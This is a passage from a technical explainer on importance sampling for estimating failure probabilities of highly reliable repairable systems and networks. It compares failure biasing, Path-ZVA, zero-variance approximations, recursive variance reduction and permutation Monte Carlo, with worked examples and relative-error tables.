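In the first equation, the total failure rate from full health is ε + ε², so B fails first with probability ε/(1 + ε) and A with probability 1/(1 + ε). Solving the last two equations gives a ≈ 2ε², and then γ ≈ ε + ε². At ε = 0.001, γ is 0.001001, and nearly all of it comes from cycles in which B fails first.

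Under simple biasing, B still fails first with probability ε/(1 + ε). Runs in which this happens end at once with weight 1, because the biasing has not changed any of their probabilities. They contribute about ε to the average squared weight, while γ² is about ε². The variance divided by γ² is therefore about 1/ε, so the relative error grows like 1/√ε.

Balanced biasing makes B fail first in half of all runs. The weight of such a run is its original probability, ε/(1 + ε), divided by ½, or about 2ε. The average squared weight is about ½ × (2ε)² = 2ε², and subtracting γ² leaves a variance of about ε². The relative error is therefore close to 1 at any small ε. A direct calculation with ρ = ½ gives:

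| ε | γ | Crude Monte Carlo | Simple biasing | Balanced biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.010 × 10⁻² | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 × 10⁻³ | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The last three columns are relative errors per run. Simple biasing is no better than crude Monte Carlo here, and in a short simulation it is more misleading. At ε = 0.001, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 runs starts with B's failure. About a quarter of the runs then end with three failures of A, and each of those runs has a weight of about 4ε². The estimate is near one in a million, with an apparent relative standard error of about 17%, but the true value is a thousand times larger. Crude Monte Carlo would usually return zero, which is easier to recognize as a bad estimate.

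### Why balanced biasing works on every system of this kind

Shahabuddin's model covers any finite system with the failure rates described earlier, each a constant times a power of ε, as long as every power is at least 1. The failure of one unit may also bring down others at once. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The system can get from any state to any other. Nakayama's example of a violation is a pair of failed components that each need the other to be working before anyone can repair them.
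- Whenever something is broken, at least one repair is possible.
- The commonest first failures do not bring the system down by themselves.

Shahabuddin proved the theorem with matrix algebra. Nakayama later developed a simpler approach that follows individual paths to failure, and the argument below uses it.

The proof starts with the probability of each step. A quantity has order εᵐ if dividing it by εᵐ gives a number that tends to a positive constant as ε goes to 0. When something is broken, a repair is always possible, so the total rate of leaving that state is roughly constant. A repair therefore has a probability of order 1, and a failure has a probability of order ε or smaller. The first failure of the cycle is an exception because only failures are possible at that point, and the most common ones have a probability of order 1.

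The order of a path is the product of the orders of its steps. In the example, the path on which B fails first has order ε, and the path with three failures of A has order ε². Let r be the lowest exponent among all paths to failure, so the dominant paths have order εʳ. The third assumption guarantees that r is at least 1.

Under balanced biasing, every step has an altered probability of at least δ, a constant that does not depend on ε (¼ in the example with ρ = ½). A path of n steps therefore has an altered probability Q of at least δⁿ, and if its original probability P has order εᵐ, so does its weight P/Q. The average squared weight is the sum of Q · (P/Q)², or P²/Q, over all paths to failure. Each path contributes a term of order ε²ᵐ, which is at most order ε²ʳ.

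That would complete the proof if there were finitely many paths. But a unit can fail, return and fail again any number of times before the system goes down, so there are infinitely many, and in principle the long ones could add up to more than the short ones. To rule this out, suppose a path contains f failure events and the system has N units. Each event takes out at most N units, so there are at most N·f repairs and the path has at most (N + 1)f steps. This limits both the number of such paths and the smallness of Q. At least f − 1 of the failures have a probability of order ε or smaller. All paths with f failure events together therefore contribute at most

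Kᶠ · ε²⁽ᶠ⁻¹⁾

for some constant K. Once ε is small enough, these bounds shrink like a geometric series, and the paths with more than r + 1 failure events contribute at most order ε²ʳ⁺² in total. Only finitely many paths have fewer. The average squared weight therefore has order ε²ʳ at most.

The same argument applied to the sum of P shows that γ has order εʳ. The variance divided by γ² stays below a constant, so the relative error is bounded.

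In the example, the contributions of long paths shrink quickly. A run can repeat a loop in which a second unit of A fails and the repairer fixes it. Each repetition multiplies the original probability P by about ε and the altered probability Q by ⅛, so it multiplies P²/Q by about 8ε², or 8 in a million at ε = 0.001.

Nakayama adds that the average length of a cycle also stays bounded as ε goes to zero, so the conclusion still holds when the computing time per run is counted.

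The step that needs δ can fail under simple biasing, because simple biasing can leave a failure with an altered probability of order ε or smaller. This cannot happen if all failure rates have the same power of ε and the probability that one failure causes another does not depend on ε. Nicola and colleagues report that Shahabuddin proved bounded relative error for simple biasing in that case.

### Which altered probabilities are good enough

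Nakayama (1996), in *General conditions for bounded relative error*, widened the question from two schemes to all of them. The paper proves a condition that any importance sampling scheme must meet to have bounded relative error on these systems. It also proves a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a class that includes every failure biasing method then in the literature. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe the class as the schemes that never give a step an altered probability of smaller order than its original one, and they generalise the condition. In the case of bounded relative error, it says that a path with original order εᵐ and altered order εᵏ must satisfy

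k ≤ 2(m − r) whenever r ≤ m < 2r.

The condition follows from the sum of P²/Q. One path contributes a term of order ε²ᵐ⁻ᵏ, which must be of no larger order than γ². Since γ² has order ε²ʳ, 2m − k must be at least 2r. Paths with m ≥ 2r need no check, because k never exceeds m in this class.

In the example, r is 1, so only paths with m = 1 matter, and they must have k = 0. The only path with m = 1 is the one on which B fails first. This path has k = 0 under balanced biasing, which therefore meets the condition, but k = 1 under simple biasing, which does not.

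Paths that hardly affect the answer can also break the condition. If B's failure rate is ε⁴ instead of ε², the dominant path is the failure of all three units of A, γ is about ε², and B's path has probability of order ε³. At ε = 0.001, B's path accounts for only about one breakdown in 1,000. Simple biasing still gives it a weight of 1, so it adds ε³, or γ²/ε, to the average squared weight. The relative error is again about 32 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. But B would fail first in only about one run in a billion, and an estimate from runs where this never happened would be 0.1% too low. An unbounded relative error can therefore be a serious fault, as in the first version of the example, or hardly matter at the rates of a real system.

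The variance must also be estimated, and in rare-event problems its estimate is often worse than that of the mean. In *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann note that the estimated variance is nearly always far too small and very occasionally enormous. They prove that bounded relative error for the variance estimate is a strictly stronger property than bounded relative error for the mean. If the standard deviation has the same order as γ, the condition of L'Ecuyer and colleagues tightens from k ≤ 2(m − r) to k ≤ 4(m − r)/3. Balanced biasing also meets the tighter condition, because it gives every path an altered order of k = 0.

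### The most likely paths to failure

Nakayama's path argument depends on a theorem about the sequences of events in cycles that end in failure. As ε goes to zero, the distribution of these sequences converges to a limit, and the sequences with positive probability in that limit are exactly the dominant paths.

Nakayama illustrates this with a system that has two units of type 1 and two of type 2, each failing at rate ε, and a single unit of type 3 that fails at rate ε³. The system goes down when all units of any one type have failed. Both units of type 1 fail with probability about ε/2, as do both units of type 2. The type 3 unit fails at the first step with probability about ε²/4. As ε goes to 0, half of all breakdowns come from type 1, half from type 2 and none from type 3.

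The convergence can be slow enough to matter. In the A and B system, with B's rate set back to ε², B fails at the first step in 99.8% of breakdowns at ε = 0.001 but in only 84% at ε = 0.1.

Nakayama used the theorem to study derivatives, which measure how much γ changes when one component's failure rate changes. Designers use them to decide which component to improve. Crude Monte Carlo estimates a component's derivative about as accurately as γ if the component's failure can trigger a step on a dominant path, or if its failure rate is among the largest. For other components, the estimate can be much less accurate. Under balanced biasing, the relative error stays bounded for every component's derivative.

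### Failure-distance biasing

Balanced biasing avoids missing a path by spreading its runs over all of them, but most of those runs follow paths that contribute little to the estimate. Suppose one disk has failed in the 36-component computer described at the start. The shortest path to system failure is now for another disk in the same cluster to fail. There are ten groups of identical units (two processor types, two controller sets and six disk clusters), so balanced biasing gives a failure in that cluster probability ρ/10, or 0.05 if ρ is one half. This ignores the small chance that one processor's failure causes another to fail.

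Carrasco proposed failure-distance biasing in 1992 to avoid this waste. The failure distance of a state is the smallest number of further component failures that would bring the system down. The program calculates it as the smallest number of working components in any minimal cut. The criticality of a failure is the amount by which it reduces this distance. The method still gives failures a total probability of ρ, but it groups them by criticality and gives more critical groups a larger share. Within a group, the simple version keeps the failures' original proportions, and the balanced version gives them equal shares.

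With everything working, the computer's failure distance is 2, because it goes down if two disks in a cluster or both controllers in a set fail. A disk or controller failure reduces the distance to 1. A processor failure leaves it at 2, since all four processors of a type must fail to bring the computer down. The method therefore gives disk and controller failures more probability from the first step. After one disk has failed, only the failure of another disk in the same cluster has a criticality of 1. If its group gets nine tenths of ρ, that failure has a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.05.

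Nicola and colleagues report that the balanced version's bounded relative error follows directly from Shahabuddin's result, and that Nakayama found an example in which the simple version might not have this property. Computing the exact distances requires finding all the minimal cuts, which is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every system. Users therefore have to limit the number of cuts they consider.

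The distance also ignores how likely each failure is. When B fails at rate ε⁴ in the earlier example, the system usually breaks down through three failures of A, but the failure distance is still 1 because B alone can stop the system. The method would choose a failure of B for most of its first steps, although B causes only one breakdown in 1,000. Nicola and colleagues conclude that the distance seems to reflect how close a system is to failure only when all failure rates have the same order and no failure triggers others.

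### Sampling with no variance

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin observe that the failure biasing schemes do not attempt to imitate zero-variance sampling. For a Markov chain, that ideal has a simple formula. If γ(x) is the probability of eventual failure from state x, the altered probability of moving from x to z is

q(x,z) = p(x,z) · γ(z) / γ(x).

These probabilities add up to 1 because of the first-step equations. The return to full health has γ = 0, so it never happens and every run ends in failure. The weight of a run through states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is the product of the ratios p/q, which are

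γ(x₀)/γ(x₁) × γ(x₁)/γ(x₂) × … × γ(xₙ₋₁)/γ(xₙ).

Everything cancels except γ(x₀)/γ(xₙ). The last state is a failed state, where γ equals 1, so every run has weight γ(x₀), the quantity being estimated.

In the A and B system at ε = 0.001, the ideal scheme makes B fail first in 99.8% of runs and A in 0.2%. If A fails first, the next event is either B's failure or a second failure of A, each with probability almost exactly one half. Balanced biasing has a relative error near 1 because it makes A fail first in half its runs instead of 0.2%. Runs under the ideal scheme have the same distribution as real breakdowns, so by Nakayama's theorem they concentrate on the dominant paths as ε shrinks.

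In practice, some approximation v replaces the unknown γ:

q(x,z) = p(x,z) · v(z) / Σ p(x,z′) · v(z′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states z′. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin start with the probability of the single most likely path from each state to failure. Finding it is a shortest-path problem in which the length of a step is −log p, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. They prove that this gives bounded relative error. If v(x)/γ(x) tends to 1 for every state, as it does when v adds up all the dominant paths from x, the relative error vanishes. They also prove that neither simple nor balanced biasing can achieve this.

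One of their tests used a computer from Shahabuddin's 1994 paper, with two processors of each of two types, two pairs of controllers and six clusters of four disks. Its failure probability per cycle is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The variance per run was 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ with balanced biasing and 2.3 × 10⁻¹² with the crudest zero-variance approximation, so the relative errors per run are about 4.3 and 0.03. Balanced biasing needs about 25,000 times as many runs for the same precision, though this comparison ignores the time each run takes.

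### Path-ZVA

The approximation needs a value of v for every state the simulation might consider, which is impractical for two billion states. Reijsbergen and colleagues designed Path-ZVA (ZVA stands for zero-variance approximation) to take a description of the model from the user and compute v only for the states where it matters.

Each step gets an integer order, the power of ε in its probability. If the user gives only a value of ε, the program picks the smallest order r for which the probability divided by εʳ is larger than ε. At ε = 0.01, a failure with probability 0.003 is 0.3 × ε and gets order 1, while one with probability 0.00005 is 0.5 × ε² and gets order 2. The distance between two states is the lowest total order of any path between them. Unlike Carrasco's distance, it accounts for how unlikely each failure is.

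A forward search then starts from the beginning of the cycle and explores states in order of distance, much like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It stops when it has covered every state no further away than system failure. It also detects and removes cycles of likely transitions, because the proofs hold only without them. A backward search from the failed state then finds the distance d(x) from each explored state x to failure and the total probability of the dominant paths from x.

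The region explored is often small. For the distributed database with a repairer for each component type, the region contains 48 of the 421,875 states, plus 84 on its border. Under first come, first served repair, it contains 84 of 2.1 billion states, plus 504 on the border. The region can be much larger in systems that rely on many spare units. If a run leaves the region, the program returns to the original probabilities for the rest of that run, so the weight stops changing.

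Path-ZVA has two versions. The distance version sets v(x) = ε^d(x), and the dominant-path version sets v(x) to the total probability of the dominant paths from x. Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the distance version has bounded relative error and that the dominant-path version has vanishing relative error. Both proofs require every transition probability to behave like a power of ε, the explored region and its border to be finite, and the program to have removed the cycles of likely transitions.

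The proof for the distance version follows the cancellation in the zero-variance formula. Every factor in a run's weight has the form

Σ p(x,z′) · v(z′) / v(z),

where x is the current state and z the next one. The sum has order ε^d(x), because some next step lies on a shortest path and no step can do better. The factor therefore has order ε^(d(x) − d(z)), and the exponents cancel along the run until only the distance from the start is left. Every run therefore has a weight of the same order as γ, though the constants can differ. Longer paths need a geometric series again, as in the proof for balanced biasing.

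In the dominant-path version, the sum equals v(x)(1 + O(ε)), where O(ε) is a quantity at most proportional to ε. All the dominant paths then have nearly the same weight. The other paths contribute only a fraction of order ε to the average squared weight. The variance divided by γ² is therefore at most of order ε, so it goes to zero as ε does.

The distance version does not always achieve this. For example, take the system solved by hand earlier, with two types and two units of each, but let the running unit of type 1 fail at rate 2ε instead of ε. After one failure, the distance to system failure is 1 whichever type failed, so the distance version treats the two cases alike. Two thirds of its runs lose both units of type 1 and get a weight of 2ε, and one third lose both units of type 2 and get a weight of ε. The average is 5ε/3, which is right, but the relative error is 0.28 however small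 ε becomes. The dominant-path version takes into account that system failure is twice as likely after a first failure of type 1 as after one of type 2. Four fifths of its runs lose both units of type 1, and all the weights are about 5ε/3.

On the A and B system, both versions have vanishing relative error because a single path dominates. At ε = 0.001, the relative error per run is about 0.03 for the distance version and 0.00006 for the dominant-path version, compared with 1 for balanced biasing.

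The backward search also gives the total probability of the dominant paths from the start of the cycle, which is most of the answer when ε is small. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore suggest adding this known amount and simulating only the rest. One variant counts every run that follows a dominant path as zero. Another calculates how often the altered probabilities produce such runs, discards those runs, and averages the weights of the others. With enough runs, the second variant always has a lower variance than the standard estimate.

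### The experiment with four units of each type

To check the theorems, Reijsbergen and colleagues used their system with four units of each of two types, for which γ is close to ε³. These are the half-widths of their 95% confidence intervals, as percentages of the estimate:

| ε | Crude Monte Carlo | Balanced biasing | Path-ZVA, distance | Path-ZVA, dominant paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.08% | 1.00% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
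| 0.01 | no estimate | 1.46% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | no estimate | 1.55% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | no estimate | 1.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The balanced biasing column levels off at about 1.5%, as expected with bounded relative error. The last column falls by a factor of about three each time ε falls by a factor of ten, which fits a relative error proportional to √ε. The distance version does better than its theorem guarantees because the two types are identical here and both dominant paths get the same weight.

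The paper gives the sample size as 10,000 runs, but its results fit a million. At ε = 0.1, crude Monte Carlo returned 1.038 × 10⁻³, which is 1,038 failures in a million runs. An estimate from 10,000 runs would have to be a multiple of 10⁻⁴. The balanced biasing results also fit a million runs. On this system, each dominant path has an original probability of ε³/2 and an altered probability of ½ × (¼)³, or 1/128, so the average squared weight is 64ε⁶ and the relative error is √63, or about 7.9, per run. A million runs would give an interval of ±1.56%, almost exactly what the table shows, while 10,000 runs would give ±15.6%.

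## How was bounded relative error proved for network unreliability?

The zero-variance formula behind Path-ZVA needs a process that moves in steps, and sampling a network's links one at a time provides them. L'Ecuyer, Rubino, Saggadi and Tuffin used this approach in *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation* (2011) and proved that the relative error stays bounded. Two older methods, recursive variance reduction and permutation Monte Carlo, replace part of the simulation with an exact calculation.

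### One link at a time

Put the links in a fixed order. When the program comes to a link with failure probability q, it already knows the states of the earlier links. Let u(0) be the probability that A and B end up disconnected if this link fails, and u(1) the same probability if it works. The ideal altered failure probability is

q·u(0) / (q·u(0) + (1 − q)·u(1)),

which is the share of the remaining failure probability that comes from cases where this link has failed. As with repairable systems, the ideal needs unknown probabilities, here u(0) and u(1). The 2011 method replaces them with v(0) and v(1), where v is the probability of the most likely minimal cut in the network that remains after deleting the failed links and merging the ends of the working ones:

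q̃ = q·v(0) / (q·v(0) + (1 − q)·v(1)).

The link then fails with probability q̃. It contributes a factor of q/q̃ to the run's weight if it fails and (1 − q)/(1 − q̃) if it works.

A maximum-flow algorithm finds the most likely cut quickly. The program gives each link a capacity of −log q, where q is the link's failure probability, so the cut with the smallest total capacity is the most likely one. If all links have the same failure probability, this is a cut with the fewest links. The method is similar to the one for repairable systems, where the most likely path was a shortest path with −log p as the length of a step.

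*Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation with Node Failures* (Rai, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to networks whose nodes can fail but whose links always work. When a node works, the program removes it and links its neighbours to each other. Rai and colleagues applied the program to the data network that controls automated metro trains and observed a bounded relative error. The order in which they drew the nodes slightly changed the relative error, and they had no rule for choosing the best order.

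### The bridge by hand

Take the five-link bridge with q = 0.01 and draw its links in the order AC, AD, CD, CB, DB. If AC fails, A depends on AD alone, so v(0) = q. If AC works, A and C merge, and the most likely cut is the pair of links at B, so v(1) = q². Then

q̃ = q² / (q² + (1 − q)q²) = 1/(2 − q) = 0.5025,

and AC fails in half of all runs instead of one in 100.

Suppose the first link fails. If AD fails too, A is cut off and v(0) = 1. If AD works, two more links must fail for the network to fail, so v(1) = q². The altered probability that AD fails is therefore 1/(1 + q − q²), or 0.990. A run in which both links fail has the weight (0.01/0.5025) × (0.01/0.990), or 2.01 × 10⁻⁴. The program can stop once both have failed, because the other links no longer affect the result.

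Now suppose AC works. Whether AD fails or not, the most likely cut has two links, so v(0) = v(1) and AD keeps its original probability of 0.01. If AD works, A, C and D have all merged and only CB and DB still lead to B. A working CB would make failure impossible, so v(1) = 0 and CB fails with certainty, as does DB. The weight is (0.99/0.4975) × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. The other cases work the same way:

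| First two links | Share of runs | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|
| AC fails, AD fails | 49.8% | 2.010 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AC works, AD works | 49.3% | 1.990 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AC works, AD fails | 0.5% | 3.960 × 10⁻⁴ |
| AC fails, AD works | 0.5% | 3.999 × 10⁻⁴ |

Every run ends in failure, and the average weight is 2.0195 × 10⁻⁴, the exact answer. The relative error per run is 0.097, compared with 70 for crude Monte Carlo. About 1% of runs have twice the usual weight, and almost all the variance comes from them. The fraction of such runs is proportional to q, so the relative error shrinks like √q.

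### Why the weights cannot spread far

The table suggests a short proof of bounded relative error. Let v be the probability of the most likely cut before the program draws a link, and let S be the denominator q·v(0) + (1 − q)·v(1). Whichever state the link takes, its contribution to the weight is S divided by the new value of v. Multiplying these contributions along a run and regrouping them gives

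weight = v(start) × the product of S/v over all links,

because v equals 1 once A and B have lost contact.

Each ratio S/v lies between 1 and 2 − q. Any cut that remains when the link works was already a cut, so v(1) is at most v. Adding the link to a cut that remains when it fails also gives a cut of the earlier network, so q·v(0) is at most v. So S is at most (1 − q)v + v = (2 − q)v. A similar comparison shows that S is at least v. With m links, every weight therefore lies between v(start) and 2ᵐ times v(start). Since v(start) is at most u, no run can return more than 2ᵐ times the true answer, however small the link failure probabilities are.

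For the dodecahedron that limit is about a billion, too large to help plan a simulation. In practice most of the ratios are 1 or very close to it, as on the bridge, and the weights stay much closer together.

In Rai and colleagues' restatement of the published theorem, the relative error is bounded if v/u tends to a positive constant in every state the program can reach. The most likely cut meets this condition because u is at least v and at most v times the number of minimal cuts.

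Vanishing relative error needs more. Consider the runs that stay common under the altered probabilities as ε goes to zero. At every link of such a run, one of these must hold:

- v/u tends to the same constant whether the link fails or works, so the error in v cancels out of q̃.
- The link almost always takes the state it has in this run, and v/u tends to 1 for that state.

The bridge meets these conditions. When the program draws AC, v/u tends to 1 whether AC works or fails. When it draws AD after AC has worked, v/u tends to 1 if AD works but to ½ if AD fails, because v then counts only one of the two remaining two-link cuts. But AD works in 99% of these runs, so the second condition holds.

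### The dodecahedron

Tuffin ran this method on the dodecahedron with 10,000 runs for each value of ε. At ε = 0.1 the estimate was 2.896 × 10⁻³, and the exact value is 2.880 × 10⁻³. At smaller ε, the estimates agreed with the series for the exact answer. The relative error per run fell at every step:

| ε | Cut-based sampling | Reducing the network after each draw | Reducing it before each draw |
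|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.0001 | 0.017 | not reported | not reported |

The scheme that raised every link's failure probability to 0.1 had a relative error of about 92 in the last row.

The relative error again shrinks like √ε. Most links keep their original failure probability, because the smallest cut has three links whether or not they fail. The exceptions are the links at A and B. When the program draws the first link at either node, it compares two equally likely events, losing that node's three links and losing the other node's three, so it gives the link a failure probability of about one half. This is correct because the dodecahedron has exactly two dominant cuts. Weights differ noticeably only in runs with some extra event, which has probability proportional to ε.

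*Graph reductions to speed up importance sampling-based static reliability estimation* adds the step behind the last two columns. As the program draws links, it also merges parallel links and links in a row, as in factoring. It can do this after each draw, or it can reduce the two networks the draw could produce beforehand and use the smaller networks to calculate v(0) and v(1). On the bridge, the rest of the network shrinks to a single link as soon as the program draws the state of AC. Reducing after the draw lowers the relative error at q = 0.01 from 0.097 to 0.005. Reducing before the draw makes v(0) and v(1) exact, so the variance is zero.

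### Three dodecahedra

In Tuffin's tests with three dodecahedra, the relative error vanished when they were in parallel, but was only bounded when they were in series.

When the three dodecahedra are in parallel, a cut of the whole network consists of one cut from each. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 dominant cuts, each with nine links, and v includes only one of them. While the program draws the links of the first dodecahedron, the other two contribute a factor of 4ε⁶ to u and ε⁶ to v. The resulting factor of ¼ cancels because it is the same whether the current link fails or works. Each dodecahedron's links therefore have the same altered probabilities as if it stood alone, and a run's weight is the product of three single-dodecahedron weights. If r is the relative error for one dodecahedron, the relative error for three is √((1 + r²)³ − 1). At ε = 0.01 this gives 0.29, and Tuffin reports 0.30.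 At ε = 0.1 it gives 3.5, but Tuffin reports 2.3, probably because 10,000 runs missed some of the rare large weights that make up much of the variance.

In series, any one of six cuts with three links each separates A from B: two in each dodecahedron, at its two end nodes. When the program draws the first link that belongs to one of these cuts, the ideal failure probability is about 1/6. But v(1) counts only one of the five other cuts, so the program compares one cut with one cut and chooses ½. If the link works, the same happens at the next cut, where the ideal value is 1/5. The six cuts end up with these shares:

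| Order in which the program reaches the cut | Ideal share of runs | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2ε³ |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/4 | 4ε³ |
| Third | 1/6 | 1/8 | 8ε³ |
| Fourth | 1/6 | 1/16 | 16ε³ |
| Fifth | 1/6 | 1/32 | 32ε³ |
| Sixth | 1/6 | 1/32 | 32ε³ |

The average weight is 6ε³, which is correct, but the average squared weight is 94ε⁶, so the relative error tends to √(94/36 − 1), or about 1.27. If v summed all the dominant cuts, as the dominant-path version of Path-ZVA sums paths, the shares would be right and the relative error would vanish.

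### Recursive variance reduction

Cancela and El Khadiri (1995), in *A recursive variance-reduction algorithm for estimating communication-network reliability*, start from a part of the answer that needs no simulation. Choose any cut C. All its links fail with probability q_C, the product of their failure probabilities, and in that case A and B certainly lose contact. Otherwise at least one link of C works. The program picks at random which link is the first to work, in some fixed order, using the original probabilities. It then deletes the links before it, merges the ends of the working one, and starts again on the smaller network G′. The estimate for network G is

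y(G) = q_C + (1 − q_C) · y(G′).

The recursion stops when A and B have merged, where y = 0, or when no route is left, where y = 1.

On the bridge with q = 0.01, the method starts with the two links at A, which contribute exactly q² to the estimate. In 99% of the remaining cases AC works, and the two links at B contribute another q². About 98% of runs return 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the rest return 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The relative error per run is 0.07, lower than with cut-based sampling.

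The relative error depends on which cut the program starts with. If it starts with the three-link cut AC, CD and DB instead, the exact part is only q³. At q = 0.01, AC works in 99% of runs, and the estimate is about q², which accounts for the cut at B but not the one at A. In the other 1% AC fails, and the estimate is about q, or 100 times larger. The average is still right, but the relative error is 4.9 at q = 0.01 and about 50 at q = 0.0001. It grows like 1/(2√q), because the cut at A, which makes up half of the answer, is counted only in a fraction q of the runs. Tuffin states that the method does not have bounded relative error in general. It does well on the dodecahedron, though, where the relative error per run is 0.84 at ε = 0.1 and 0.71 at each smaller value.

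The remedy is again to approximate zero-variance sampling. Tuffin samples the link in position j as the first working link with probability proportional to its original probability of being first, multiplied by the probability of the most likely cut in the resulting network. On the bridge with the badly chosen cut, the cases "AC works" and "AC fails, CD works" then each get nearly half the runs, and the relative error at q = 0.01 drops from 4.9 to 0.0007. In proofs of the same form as before, Tuffin shows that the relative error is bounded if the approximation has the same order as the true unreliability, and vanishes if their ratio tends to 1. The probability of the most likely cut always meets the first condition. On the dodecahedron, the combined method had a relative error of 0.28 at ε = 0.1 and 0.005 at ε = 0.0001, about a third of the value for cut-based sampling alone.

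These guarantees apply only as the links become very reliable. Tuffin found that the combined method's variance was almost four times that of crude Monte Carlo on the Arpanet, an early computer network, with links that fail 30% of the time.

### Keeping only the order of repairs

In permutation Monte Carlo, every link is broken at time 0 and each is repaired at a random time. If the repair times are exponentially distributed with rate −ln q, a link is still broken at time 1 with probability e^(ln q) = q, so the network at time 1 has exactly the same distribution as the original network. Elperin, Gertsbakh and Lomonosov (1991), in *Estimation of Network Reliability Using Graph Evolution Models*, sampled only the order of the repairs. The program finds the position c in that order of the repair that first connects A and B, then calculates the probability that this repair comes after time 1.

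That probability has a formula. Before the j-th repair, the waiting time for the next one is memoryless with a rate Λⱼ equal to the sum of the rates of all links still broken. The network is still down at time 1 if the first c waiting times add up to more than 1, which happens with probability

Z = Σ e^(−Λⱼ) · Π Λₖ/(Λₖ − Λⱼ),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to c and each product over all k from 1 to c except j. The estimate is the average of Z over many random orders. No run returns a plain yes or no.

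If all links fail with the same probability, every order is equally likely and Z is the probability that more than m − c of the m links are still broken at time 1. On the bridge, the second repair connects A and B in one order out of five, the third in three out of five, and the fourth in one out of five. At q = 0.01 the values of Z are:

| Repair that connects A and B | Probability | Z |
|---|---|---|
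| Second | 1/5 | 4.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third | 3/5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fourth | 1/5 | 9.80 × 10⁻⁴ |

The average is again 2.0195 × 10⁻⁴. The relative error is 1.93, and it tends to 2 as q goes to zero. Nearly all of the average comes from the one-fifth of orders in which both links at A, or both at B, come back last. Elperin and colleagues also point out that the same random orders can be reused for several failure probabilities, since only Z has to be recalculated.

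The same reasoning applies to any network with m equally reliable links. If the network has N smallest cuts, each with k links, the squared relative error tends to C(m,k)/N − 1, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k links out of m. For the dodecahedron this is 4,060/2 − 1, so the relative error tends to about 45, which is bounded but larger than for every other method in this section.

### The turnip

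The refinement is to remove links that no longer matter. Once repairs have joined two nodes by some route, a broken link between them cannot affect whether A and B are connected, so the program removes it and subtracts its rate from Λⱼ. This version is called Lomonosov's turnip, after one of its inventors. *Splitting Sequential Monte Carlo for Efficient Unreliability Estimation of Highly Reliable Networks* (Vaisman, Kroese and Gertsbakh, 2016) explains that plain permutation Monte Carlo mostly produces orders that connect the network early, while late connections have most of the weight. Removing links helps because it makes long sequences more likely.

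On the bridge, suppose the first three repairs are CB, DB and AC. Just before AC connects A, the plain method counts three broken links, AC, AD and CD, and returns a Z of order q³. But C and D are already connected through B, so only the breaks in AC and AD separate A from the other nodes. The turnip drops CD and returns a Z of order q². Three runs in five now have a Z of order q², instead of one in five, and the relative error tends to 0.82 instead of 2. On the dodecahedron with ε = 0.02, Elperin and colleagues measured a relative error of 4.1 with this refinement and 43 without it. Tuffin lists 3.0, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 for ε from 0.1 down to 0.0001 under the name permutation Monte Carlo, and these figures fit the refined version.

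### Why a fixed network gives a bound

Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015), in *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula*, give a proof that takes a few lines. Let p(π) be the probability of drawing the order π and Z(π) the value that the program returns for it. The unreliability u is the sum of p(π)·Z(π) over all orders, so no single term can exceed u, and

Z(π) ≤ u / p(π).

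A fixed network has a finite number of orders. If each has a probability of at least δ, where δ does not depend on ε, then no run returns more than u/δ and the squared relative error is at most 1/δ − 1. On the bridge, we can group the orders by the repair that connects A and B, which gives δ = 1/5. The bound is then 4, which equals the limit calculated above.

The probabilities p(π) depend only on the ratios between the repair rates, and the logarithm keeps these ratios moderate. At ε = 0.001, a link that fails with probability ε has a repair rate of 6.9, and one that fails with probability ε⁴ has a rate of 27.6. The failure probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, but the rates differ only by a factor of four, which is the same for any ε. Permutation Monte Carlo can therefore handle links of very different quality without adjustment.

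Elperin and colleagues had already proved in 1991 that, on a given network, a single bound on the turnip's relative error holds for all link failure probabilities. They asked whether one constant could bound the error for networks of every size. *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* lists the turnip and the importance sampling variants of recursive variance reduction as methods with bounded relative error, but adds that the value of the bound is typically unknown.

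### Links that fail together

All these methods assume that links fail independently, but in real networks a power cut or a severed cable duct can take out several links at once. Botev and colleagues model this with shocks, following a construction by Marshall and Olkin. Each shock occurs at an exponentially distributed random time with its own rate and causes every link on its list to fail. The network is evaluated at time 1. The model can also represent cascades. If the failure of one group of links brings down a second group with probability p, the modeller splits the first group's shock into one that hits only the first group, with a fraction 1 − p of the original rate, and one that hits both, with the remaining fraction p. The model cannot represent links whose failures make each other less likely, but Botev and colleagues consider such links rarely realistic.

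Links no longer have independent repair times here, so the program draws a random order of shocks instead. It can start with a working network and add shocks until A and B are disconnected, then calculate the probability that this happens before time 1. It can also start with every shock in force and remove them one at a time. A link then returns to service once every shock that affects it has been removed. Botev and colleagues call the removals anti-shocks. If a shock has rate λ, its anti-shock has rate −ln(1 − e^(−λ)), so that the shock is still in force at time 1 with the right probability.

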